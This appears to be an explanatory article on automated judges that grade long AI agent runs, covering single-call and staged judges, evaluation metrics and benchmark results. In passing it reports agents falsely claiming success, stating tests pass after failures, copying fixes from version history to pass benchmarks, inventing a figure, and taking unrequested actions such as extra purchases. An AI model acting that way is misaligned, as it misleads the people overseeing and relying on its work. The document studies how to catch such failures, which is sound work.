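# Automated graders for long agent tasks: single-call judges and judges that inspect the environment

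## What does it take to grade a long agent task automatically?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing one action after another, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies those tools and manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. Each run produces a trajectory, or transcript, which records the agent's messages, actions and observations in order. It also leaves an environment state, which consists of the files, database records, sent messages and application settings that exist when the agent stops. A grader turns one or both of these into a score. The grader can be a person, a script or a language model, and a language model used this way is usually called a judge.

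Agent tasks have become long. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 108 desktop workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the benchmark's first version.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to update the department's budget workbook with the third-quarter figures, keep its formulas, and email it to the finance team only. The agent finds the figures in three attachments, types them in, saves the file, emails it to a group called Finance, and reports that it has finished. To decide whether the agent succeeded, the grader has to check that the figures are correct, that the totals still contain formulas rather than pasted numbers (a screenshot of the sheet can look the same either way), that the agent emailed the saved version,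 and that the Finance group has no members from outside the finance team. A list of requirements like this is called a rubric. Each item is a criterion, which the grader usually marks as met or unmet.

### Why an answer key rarely works

The simplest grader compares the agent's result with a stored correct one. It could easily reject a correct workbook, because the agent may add a column or a new sheet, order the rows by date or by department, and total them with any of several formulas. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing judges, gives similar examples of spreadsheets whose records appear in different orders and a logo that satisfies the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel.

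A script can allow only for the variations its writer thought of beforehand. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the user a better result, but failed the test as written.

Some requirements can also be described in prose but not checked by a script. In *OSWorld 2.0*, scripts do most of the grading, testing the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. A model judges questions such as whether an email suits its context or an edited image meets a visual requirement, and these account for 11.53% of the total score. That share probably understates how much ordinary office work needs judgement, because the team tightened the instruction or dropped the task when it could not define the range of valid outputs, and a manager who needs a budget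 sent out does neither.

Then there are side effects. "Finance team only" is a prohibition that the manager happened to state, but nobody writes down everything an agent should leave alone. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the case of an agent that buys the right product and an unrequested warranty with it. Their judge makes a separate pass over the run to look for such extras, since a rubric that someone writes before the run cannot list every way of going wrong. In *AgentHorizon*, 232 of the 850 failing items are of this type: the recording achieves the goal and also does something harmful or unwanted, such as publishing a changelog that nobody had asked for. (The number says little about how often agents do this. People made the recordings, and the failures come from swapping the instructions of two similar tasks.)

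### Why people cannot read every run

An experienced reviewer can handle all of this case by case, but it takes time. Human reviewers spent 212.5 hours on those 850 failing items, or a quarter of an hour each, though they only had to confirm that a recording did not satisfy the instruction now attached to it. The median item in the benchmark has 121 steps, and the decisive moment can be hard to find. One 115-step recording is paired with a request for a logo with a triangle. The person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports the design as asked, so nearly every frame looks right.

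Evaluations of agents produce far more runs than that. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests many agents on many benchmarks, collected 21,730 runs containing over 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 115,000 tokens per run. Reading each run once, at a quarter of an hour per run, would take about 5,400 hours. The project used a language model to help analyse the logs from four of its benchmarks. Longer tasks are harder to review by hand. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) say that transcripts can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and that judging open-ended work takes reviewers with expertise in the field.

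*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some transcripts in full, skimming the beginnings and ends of others, and looking closely at suspicious ones, such as successful runs that finished in very few steps. Sampling transcripts this way is good for learning what kinds of thing go wrong, but it does not give every run a score, which a leaderboard or training process needs.

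So models do the grading even where people would be the first choice. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the example of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. OpenAI designed it for expert reviewers, but the results people commonly share come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model assigns the grades. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in an essay on trends in agent evaluation that the tools evaluators use to get through large numbers of transcripts also need to be evaluated.

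### Where the evidence is, and what the score is about

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the workbook example, the transcript contains the agent's statement that it emailed the finance team, while the mail system holds the message and its list of recipients.

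A transcript can give a misleading picture of what happened in the environment even when the agent doesn't lie. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to exactly the group the user named. The transcript reads like routine internal email, and a judge has to query the environment to find out that the group has an external member. The final state can also be incomplete evidence. In one of their experiments, an agent had deleted some documents, and a judge that could see only the state could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

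A separate choice concerns what the score is supposed to measure. An outcome score records whether the agent achieved the user's goal. A process score records how well the agent acted, given what it could control. Rosset and colleagues compute both for every run. Their outcome score is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Their process score comes from a rubric with points:

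$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on the criteria that apply}}$$

An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no credentials earns full process credit and fails on outcome. An agent that picks the wrong product or gives up after one attempt also loses process points, because it could have avoided the mistake. If an agent finishes a budget workbook but can't email it because the mail server is down, and it clearly reports the problem, it has acted well even though the finance team hasn't received the workbook.

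An agent can also pass the tests without using the skill they are meant to measure, which matters at least as much. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that "fix" a bug by copying the patch from the project's version history. Someone who looks only at the result will assume the agent worked out the fix itself. The paper concludes that outcomes alone cannot support the inferences people draw from benchmark scores.

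Anthropic, on the other hand, advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's guide advises against tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents often find valid routes that nobody foresaw, but it also recommends reading transcripts regularly. In the workbook task, it doesn't matter whether the agent typed the figures into cells or wrote them with a short program. But if the agent first emailed a draft to the whole company and then deleted the sent copy, that matters a great deal, and the transcript may be the only evidence of it.

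A judge can try to infer an outcome score from a transcript without accessing the environment. Its error rate depends on what it can inspect.

### Two formal definitions

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define a judge with a fixed context as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

$x$ is the object under evaluation (such as a transcript), $C$ is its context, such as the task and a rubric, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge starts with all the case-specific information it will get, in $x$ and $C$. If neither includes the membership of the Finance group, the judge cannot recover it by reasoning more carefully. Nor can it recover a fact about the outside world that the judge model never learned and that is also missing from both.

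An agentic judge can go and get what is missing. It begins with a working state $s_0$, which holds $x$ and any initial context, and then repeats a loop:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the judge uses its policy $\pi$ to choose a check $a_t$, such as opening a file. The function $\Omega$, which represents whatever responds to the check (e.g. a file system, database or search engine), returns an observation $o_t$. The update $u$ adds this observation to the working state $s$, which is what the judge has gathered so far, not the state of the environment. After $T$ steps the judge gives its verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

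Under the survey's broad definition, the policy $\pi$ may be a sequence of checks that a developer fixed in advance, so a pipeline that always retrieves evidence and then scores it counts as agentic. A narrower usage is more helpful for comparing cost and accuracy. In this usage, a staged judge follows a fixed sequence of model calls, while an agentic judge chooses its next check based on what it has found, until it reaches a verdict.

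### Five designs, ordered by the evidence they can reach

| Design | Evidence within reach | What determines the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | The particular facts about the state or output that its author named | The script; no model call |
| Single-call judge | Whatever fits in one prompt, normally the task and the transcript | Nothing; there is one reading |
| Staged judge | The recorded run, from which earlier calls select or extract evidence | A fixed sequence |
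| Transcript-searching judge | Any part of the recorded run, such as stored screenshots and logs | The judge |
| Environment-inspecting judge | The environment state itself, often together with the transcript | The judge |

The programmatic check is at the top because it tests only the conditions in its script, even though it opens the real workbook. For example, a script that tests whether the totals contain formulas will pass a workbook even if the agent has wiped the neighbouring sheet.

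Rosset and colleagues built a staged judge. One call writes a rubric from the task alone, further calls rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and later calls score the rubric using the highest-rated screenshots. The agentic judges in *AgentHorizon* search the transcript. They run in coding harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code, and choose which screenshots and action logs to open. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the judge inspect the environment. They re-execute the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge query the files, databases or office documents in it.

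Having tools and having access to the environment are separate properties, though the phrase "agent as a judge" tends to obscure the difference. Shi and colleagues list them in separate columns when they compare benchmarks for judges. A judge with tools for searching the transcript could spend an hour on the workbook run, but if the agent never expanded the Finance group on screen, no stored screenshot contains the answer. A single-call judge can have access without tools if someone exports every formula and the group's member list and pastes them into the prompt. This works as long as that person knows beforehand which facts will matter.

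If an environment-inspecting judge beats a single-call judge, the gain may come from the extra evidence, the extra steps, or both. Setia and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier system that combined fixed rules that checked a phone's state with a model that read screenshots. Together, the rules and the model caught more than either did alone, but they differed both in what they read and in how they read it, so we can't tell from the result which difference was responsible.

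### Measuring how good a judge is

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks like the workbook task, and careful human review establishes that 40 succeeded and 60 failed. A judge then grades the same attempts and accepts 30 of the 40 successes and 12 of the 60 failures.

Its false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts: 12 of 60, or 20%. Its false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects: 10 of 40, or 25%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic graders that supply training rewards, writes these as conditional probabilities. With $r^*$ for the true result and $\tilde{r}$ for the judge's verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure), they are

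$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1).$$

Precision is the share of a judge's acceptances that are correct. The judge accepted 42 runs and was right about 30 of them, so its precision is 71%, and more than a quarter of its acceptances are mistakes. Its false positive rate of 20% is the share of failed runs that it accepted.

The remaining measures combine these counts. Recall is the share of successes that the judge accepts, here 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.73. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes (75%) and the accuracy on failures (80%), which comes to 77.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects plain agreement for luck. The judge agrees with the human labels on 78 runs out of 100. Two graders who accepted 42% and 40% of runs at random would agree on $0.42 \times 0.40 + 0.58 \times 0.60 = 51.6\%$ of them. Kappa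 is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.516}{1 - 0.516} \approx 0.55$$

Several of these numbers depend on how often the agent succeeds, even when the judge itself stays the same. Give this judge a harder set of 200 runs with only 20 successes, and keep both error rates where they were:

| Measure | 40 of 100 runs succeed | 20 of 200 runs succeed |
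|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Plain accuracy | 78% | 79.5% |
| Precision | 71% | 29% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.33 |

On the harder set, most of the runs that the judge accepts are failures, even though plain accuracy has gone up slightly. This is why results from different papers are hard to compare directly. Lù and colleagues report balanced accuracy, Shi and colleagues report F1, and Rosset and colleagues report kappa and the false positive rate.

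F1 needs care because it ignores correctly rejected failures. A judge that accepts every run in the original set of 100 gets an F1 of 0.57, even though its balanced accuracy is 50% and its kappa is zero. Setia and colleagues therefore report F1 next to the F1 that an always-accept judge would get, which is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ when a fraction $\pi$ of the cases is positive.

Papers also differ in how they count cases where a judge returns no usable verdict. Lù and colleagues count a missing or malformed answer as an error. Setia and colleagues count a judge that never observed the relevant evidence as abstaining, exclude those cases from their paired comparisons, and separately report the share of cases that received a verdict. A judge that gives no verdict on the ten hardest of a hundred runs will look noticeably better under the second convention.

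## How does a single-call judge work, and what happens as the transcript grows?

A single-call judge grades a run from a prompt, and how the run is converted into that prompt determines much of what the judge can get right.

### Turning a run into a prompt

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, describe a web agent's run as a sequence of observations $o$, each followed by the agent's stated reason $r$ and its action $a$. A conversion function $R_j$, which differs from one judge to the next, produces the judge's input $p$:

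$$p = R_j(o_1, r_1, a_1, o_2, r_2, a_2, \ldots, o_n)$$

AgentRewardBench's own judge gets the page address, action and reason for every step, but only the final observation, which is either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text listing of the elements on a page). According to Rosset and colleagues, the evaluator from WebVoyager, an earlier web-agent project, gets all the screenshots (the last 30 if there are too many) and the agent's final answer, but not the action history. In the workbook task, the AgentRewardBench judge would get the agent's remark that it had picked the finance group, but not the screen on which it did so. The WebVoyager judge would get that screen, unless it came before the last 30 screenshots.

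Long text usually gets cut. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a small monitor that predicts, during a run, whether the agent will fail. Its input covers up to three recent steps, with 700 characters of each action and 900 of each observation. If the result still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the software removes text from the middle and marks the gap. The commercial models used as comparison judges get the same shortened text. Since 900 characters hold perhaps thirty email addresses, if a tool listed the Finance group's members and the outsider was fortieth, the judge would see only colleagues.

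Screenshots can be missing from the transcript or reduced in size. Shi and colleagues print the log of a run in which an agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The five entries are two clicks, a drag from (325, 364) to (700, 364), another click, and a declaration that the task is done, each with the name of a screenshot file. The log also records that the software carried out the drag to (700, 364) at (1050, 546), one and a half times as far along each axis, so the agent was evidently working from a reduced copy of the screen. As plain text, this log shows a judge that the pointer moved right with the button held down, but not whether the picture was under the pointer.

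### The prompt and the verdict

Shi and colleagues, for example, use a short prompt to judge tasks on files and databases. It tells the model to act as an impartial evaluator and has two slots, one for the task description and one for the trajectory. The judge must use only what is in those slots. It should pass the run only if every required step is present, all calculations and file operations are correct, the output format matches exactly, nothing required is missing, and nothing disallowed is included. It may reason step by step first but must not suggest fixes. It ends its reply with the word RESULT and either PASS or FAIL.

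The judge has to decide from the transcript alone whether the file operations were correct. If the transcript contains the finished file, the judge can read it and check. If it contains only a write command and the words "Task completed", the judge has to guess, and the format doesn't allow "can't tell" as an answer. Under the same team's looser prompt for desktop tasks, the judge decides whether the run follows logical steps and achieves the intended goal, then ends its reply with TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets.

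The AgentRewardBench prompt asks four questions at once: did the agent succeed, did it do anything unnecessary that could have side effects, how efficient was it, and did it go round in circles? Each answer goes inside its own tag. (The instructions promise the judge the first and last screenshots, while the message template has a slot only for the last. The model will answer anyway, which makes this sort of slip easy to miss.)

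A program then searches the reply for the label. This is usually trivial, but Shi and colleagues describe a case where it seems to have gone wrong. A judge with tools found that a required file did not exist and reasoned that the run had failed, but the recorded verdict was PASS. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier one. A single-call judge that reasons before it answers carries the same risk.

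### How often the verdicts matched expert labels

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts on web agents labelled every run for success, side effects and repetition. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how well any judge could do.

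The team then tested 12 judges on the 1,106 runs in its test set. These are some of the results for success, with the benchmarks' own scripts for comparison:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| AER-C: GPT-4o with a caption of the final screen | 67.7% | 71.9% |
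| NNetNav: Llama 3.3 with a summary of every page change | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |

(AER-C and NNetNav use extra model calls to write the caption or the summaries, so they are not strictly single-call judges. The extra calls did not help.)

No judge reached 70% precision, and Lù and colleagues conclude that such judges are not yet a reliable way to assess agents. Precision was low in large part because the agents succeeded in only 27% of the runs. The published rates work out to 351 runs accepted by the GPT-4o judge, of which 245 were successes and 106 were failures. The test set has 811 failures, so the judge's false positive rate was 13%. With the same error rates and agents that succeed half the time, its precision would be 86%.

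The side-effect verdicts were much worse. The same judge caught 66 of the 72 runs with side effects, but it flagged about 860 runs in total. Its precision was 7.7%, compared with 6.5% for flagging every run. For repetition, it had 80% precision and 97% recall. The difference makes sense because a list of actions shows a loop but often doesn't show the harm done by an extra click.

An ablation with GPT-4o mini suggests that the judge based its success verdicts mostly on the agent's own account of what it was doing. The judge had 64.5% precision and 78.3% recall with the final screenshot alone, compared with 60.7% and 73.9% with no view of the final page. Several of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe fit this explanation. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In a different kind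 of error, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent only put it in the cart, and the judge reported a purchase.

The judge's errors also affect some agents more than others. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their ranking.

### What newer models changed

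*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) is the closest later counterpart. It covers 931 runs of phone agents and six judging methods, one of them adapted from AgentRewardBench, across five models. A deliberately simple judge reached up to 90.9% accuracy, which is a different measure from the "below 70% precision" figure. The 2025 GPT-4o judge was right about 950 of its 1,106 runs, an accuracy of 86%. The five-point gap in accuracy comes from different tasks, so rerunning the old test with current models would give a better comparison.

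The choice of model still matters a great deal. No method was best throughout on the phone runs, and when Shi and colleagues tested their single-call prompts on models from 2025, F1 ranged from 53.5% for GPT-5.1 to 75% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Locating errors inside a long trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a harder task than reaching a verdict on a whole run. The models had to find every error in the run, classify it and give the step where it happened. The 148 traces come from agents answering web research questions (the GAIA benchmark) and fixing software bugs (SWE-bench). Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in them, such as invented tool results, ignored instructions and pointless repeated calls.

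The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both an error's type and its location right 18% of the time on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench, or 11% overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 4.7% on GAIA, but its overall scores for the same traces had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores. A judge can evidently rank runs much as people do and still be very poor at finding the faulty step.

Errors in which the agent lost track of earlier context were among the hardest to detect, and nearly every model had an F1 of zero on them. To catch one, a judge has to connect an instruction or a result with an action that may come many steps later.

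Newer models do better on shorter runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests models on labelling each step in 1,000 runs, few of them longer than 15 steps. Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on, labelled 82% of the steps correctly and found the first error (or correctly found none) in 66% of the runs.

### When the run no longer fits

Long transcripts are hard to judge for several reasons, which have different remedies. The simplest is that the transcript exceeds the model's context window, the maximum length of its input. In TRAIL, the SWE-bench traces did not fit in the context windows of three of the eight models.

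Rao and Li report in *Beyond 1M+ Tokens* that 20% of the trajectories on their company's platform exceed one million tokens, the context window of many current frontier models. The company, Judgment Labs, sells agentic judges, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, and its customers may not be typical. In TRAIL, a public dataset, traces average 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench, as counted by GPT-4.1's tokenizer, and the longest has 7.5 million. These are raw logs from early-2025 agents, full of identifiers and timestamps that a converter could strip out. They show that runs of this size existed well before the current models, but not what share of today's runs is too long for a single call.

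Length limits can also make a judge look worse than it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests models on 243 items, each with a context of up to 64,000 tokens and two candidate responses, and the judge picks the better response. Two of the models have context windows of 32,000 tokens, and the test counts inputs they reject as errors. Their overall accuracy was about 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but they scored 74% and 70% on the items that fit.

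If the software trims a transcript to fit, the problem is harder to notice than an outright rejection, because the judge still returns an ordinary-looking verdict after reading only part of the run.

### When the run fits but the judge misses the evidence

Rao and Li describe a coding agent that states in its final report that all tests pass, although a test run failed 230 turns earlier. The judge has to connect the two, even though the report looks like an ordinary summary and the failure looks like something the agent may have fixed later. This could plausibly get harder as the transcript adds more text between them and more material that resembles evidence.

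Several studies have found that judges do worse on longer runs. In TRAIL, every performance measure falls as traces get longer, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.38. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had judges choose the better of two runs and found that accuracy drops sharply on long ones. *DeFA* (2026) uses about nine model calls per run to find the step that caused a failure. It identifies the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

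None of this evidence isolates the effect of length, though, because long runs tend to come from hard tasks. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, the long runs are mostly about planning and recovering from errors, while the short ones are mostly about whether the agent needed a tool at all. Picking the one right step out of a hundred is also harder than picking it out of twenty, even for a judge that reads both runs equally well. AgentProcessBench doesn't separate length from difficulty either. When its judges move from simple web questions to the longer and harder GAIA tasks, Gemini 3 Flash (without reasoning) loses 3 points of accuracy on individual steps and 17 on finding the first error. A small model, Qwen3-4B, loses 23 and 30. Stronger models lose less accuracy when length and difficulty increase together.

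To test whether length itself makes a judge less accurate, a study would keep the judge and the failure fixed and add irrelevant steps. Few studies do this. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes close, using synthetic transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, and finds that length affects some models more than others. Two of its seven monitoring models were near-perfect on short transcripts but barely above chance on long ones. A judge's accuracy on short runs therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on long ones.

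Rao and Li cover far greater lengths. They built 100 trajectories, 20 each at 100,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 2 million tokens, planted failures in them, and asked the same five models to cite every failure. At around 100,000 tokens, two of the models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5, reached an F1 of 0.94 to 0.98 with a single call. By 500,000 tokens, every model was between 0.61 and 0.68. This drop mixes the effect of length with that of a change in method. When a transcript exceeds a model's window, their setup switches from a single call to extracting evidence chunk by chunk, and they describe the lower scores as what happens once the judge has to chunk.

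### When one pass has to cover more requirements

Longer tasks also have more requirements. Suppose that a judge checks $n$ requirements, gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and accepts a run only if it marks all of them as met. Then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{success}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.98$ and 27 requirements, about the average number of checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*, the judge accepts only 58% of successful runs. It would accept a run with a single unmet requirement about 1% of the time. In this model, a longer list makes a judge too strict. Real judges don't work through a list so faithfully, and skipping a requirement, as with the cereal, makes a judge too lenient.

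AgentRewardBench allows a rough check. WorkArena consists of basic tasks in an office software platform, and WorkArena++ combines several subtasks into one. Here is the GPT-4o judge on both, with counts worked back from the published rates:

| | WorkArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 37 of 64 | 52 of 348 |
| Precision | 94.6% | 63.0% |
| Failures the judge accepted | 2 of 27 (7%) | 17 of 296 (6%) |
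| Successes the judge rejected | 2 of 37 (5%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |

Precision fell because successes were rarer and the judge rejected nearly half of them. It accepted failures at about the same rate as before. The formula predicts this pattern, but the runs on WorkArena++ also differ in length and difficulty, so the support is weak.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) takes the single-call judge to an extreme. Its judge reads a whole desktop run, often hundreds of steps, and decides for each step which of tens of subgoals it serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the agent makes progress on it. The team explored many designs before settling on one request for the entire trajectory. Their choice suggests that a long list of requirements doesn't always have to be split up, but they didn't arrive at it by measuring the effect of list length. Giving the same judge the same runs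 with more and more requirements would settle the question, but that experiment seems to be the least studied of all.

### Where one call is enough

A single call can do very well when the transcript is short enough and contains the evidence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk in which a script produces correct runs and a second program inserts one faulty step into some of them, so the correct label for all 400 runs is known. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, first received only the user's request and the final reply. For four types of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs.

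That sounds like partial success, but these faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical to that of the corresponding clean run. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one flag rate from the other:

$$D = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean run it came from})$$

For these faults, $D$ was zero, meaning the judge's apparent detections were just its usual false alarms. When the same model was told to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 clean runs. This improvement didn't require a stronger model or access to the environment. However, the perfect score won't carry over to messy office work, because the support desk is artificial and its faults are clear-cut.

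A single call also costs little on short runs, and its input is fixed. A developer can store the prompt, send it to a different model next month, and know that any change in the verdict comes from the model or from random variation, which a few repeats will reveal. A judge that looks things up may find a different web page or a changed database on the second run. A fixed input also makes disputes easier to settle, because a person can read exactly what the judge read.

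Rao and Li report that on transcripts of around 100,000 tokens, GLM 5.3 and Haiku 5.5 did at least as well with one call as when they searched the transcript with tools. Rao and Li have a commercial interest in the opposite result.

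## Can a judge do better by selecting the evidence before it decides?

A single-call judge has to find the evidence and weigh it in the same call. A staged judge uses earlier calls to select the relevant parts of the recorded run and a later call to decide from those parts. Both judges work from the same record, so any gain in accuracy has to come from better use of that record.

### Two early pipelines

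*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge for web agents. One call extracts the key points of the task from its description, without adding anything the user didn't state. A separate call for each screenshot then describes it and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The last call receives the task, the key points, the list of actions and every screenshot that scored 3 or more, and returns success or failure.

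WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing answer because the team found that these answers often contain invented claims. This prevents a false claim of success from misleading the judge, but WebJudge also can't detect when an agent finds the right page and then reports the wrong number.

People labelled the runs of six agents on 300 tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with their labels 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager evaluator, which gets all the screenshots, and 79.5% for a judge that gets only the last one. On the longest runs, agreement fell steeply for the other two judges, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high up to about 80 steps.

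Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because WebJudge's final prompt also contains detailed rules that suit this benchmark. For example, an agent fails if it filters for items under $25 when the user asked for items under $50. On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge reached 73.7% precision with GPT-4o, a modest improvement over the 69.8% of the best single-call judge with the same model. With o4-mini, WebJudge's precision rose to 82.0%, but it became so strict that its recall was low.

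The judge in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) selects files instead of screenshots. PaperBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics, written with an author of each paper, break 20 replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, which the judge grades separately. A submission is often too long for the context window, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten.

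The type of criterion also determines what the judge can see. To decide whether code looks correct, it gets the source files but no logs. To decide whether a result matches the paper, it gets the logs and output files but not the source, so it can't credit a result just because the code looks plausible. The final score is a weighted average of the criteria, so one wrong verdict shifts it a little. If the judge required every criterion to be met, wrongly failing one would reject the whole submission.

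This judge, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 against human grades on replications of five papers, and it cost about $66 per submission. Random verdicts scored 0.49. The team says the judge is still less accurate than an expert, but an expert needs tens of hours per submission.

### Writing the rubric before seeing the run

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a much more elaborate pipeline, with about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Its first call writes a rubric from the task alone. In an early version, one call both wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it, and the model tended to write criteria that matched whatever the agent had done.

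A rubric that a model writes in advance has its own problems. They appear in the process score, which is the points earned divided by the points available. When the team needs a yes or no, it counts a score of 0.8 or more as success.

Rubrics commonly include criteria that the user never requested, which are easy to miss because they look reasonable. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria. In one example, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, which raised the maximum score with points the agent had no reason to earn. The run scored 5 out of 9 (0.56) on that rubric and 5 out of 6 (0.83) on a corrected one, which changed the result from failure to success. The fix was to tell the rubric writer to include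 only what the task requires.

Criteria can also overlap, so that the agent loses points several times for a single mistake. The team calls these cascading errors. In one run, the user wanted the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then competently looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the wrong choice but grades the lookup on the information the agent had at that point. The outcome is still a failure, because the user got the wrong person's net worth.

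Some criteria depend on facts that are unknown until the agent tries the task. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or a note that no such flight was available. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether there were direct flights, and 4 for reporting the seat price if there were. Direct flights existed, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been none, the third criterion would have been excluded from both the points earned and the points available, and the same work on the first two would have scored 9/9.

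### Matching screenshots to criteria

In the next stage, the judge rates every screenshot against every criterion, using one call per screenshot, which produces a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and then buy it on Amazon. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for both shopping criteria, while the last scored 10 for progress towards the purchase. High scores usually run diagonally across the table because agents tend to work through a task in order.

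For each criterion, the pipeline keeps the $k$ highest-rated screenshots, where $k$ is small, such as five. It breaks ties in favour of the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state. Once it has a highly relevant screenshot for a criterion, it can also drop weaker ones from earlier in the run.

WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task. Scoring each screenshot separately for each requirement matters when the evidence for a requirement is on screen only briefly. In the workbook task, most screenshots show figures and formulas, and the one that shows the email's recipients might get a low score for the task as a whole. It would still rank at or near the top for the "finance team only" requirement.

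Further calls extract what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. The pipeline first scored the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions. It now scores it again with the visual evidence added, and that evidence takes precedence over the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores can reveal that the agent made something up. One agent reported that a captioning model improved a standard measure by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%, an error that a person skimming the run could easily miss.

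The judge then looks for unrequested side effects in a separate pass, since the table has no column for them. In one case, the user only wanted to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor, but the agent also added the sensor to the shopping cart. A side effect like this lowers the process score according to its severity and nearly always makes the outcome a failure.

Another call judges the outcome by what the user mainly wanted, so an agent can pass after rounding $5.95 to $6 but not after buying something extra. To reduce random variation, the pipeline can repeat the final steps several times, then take the median process score and a majority vote on the outcome. A last step classifies any failures and identifies where in the run each occurred. Even without repeats, grading a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took more than 60 model calls.

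### How often it agreed with people

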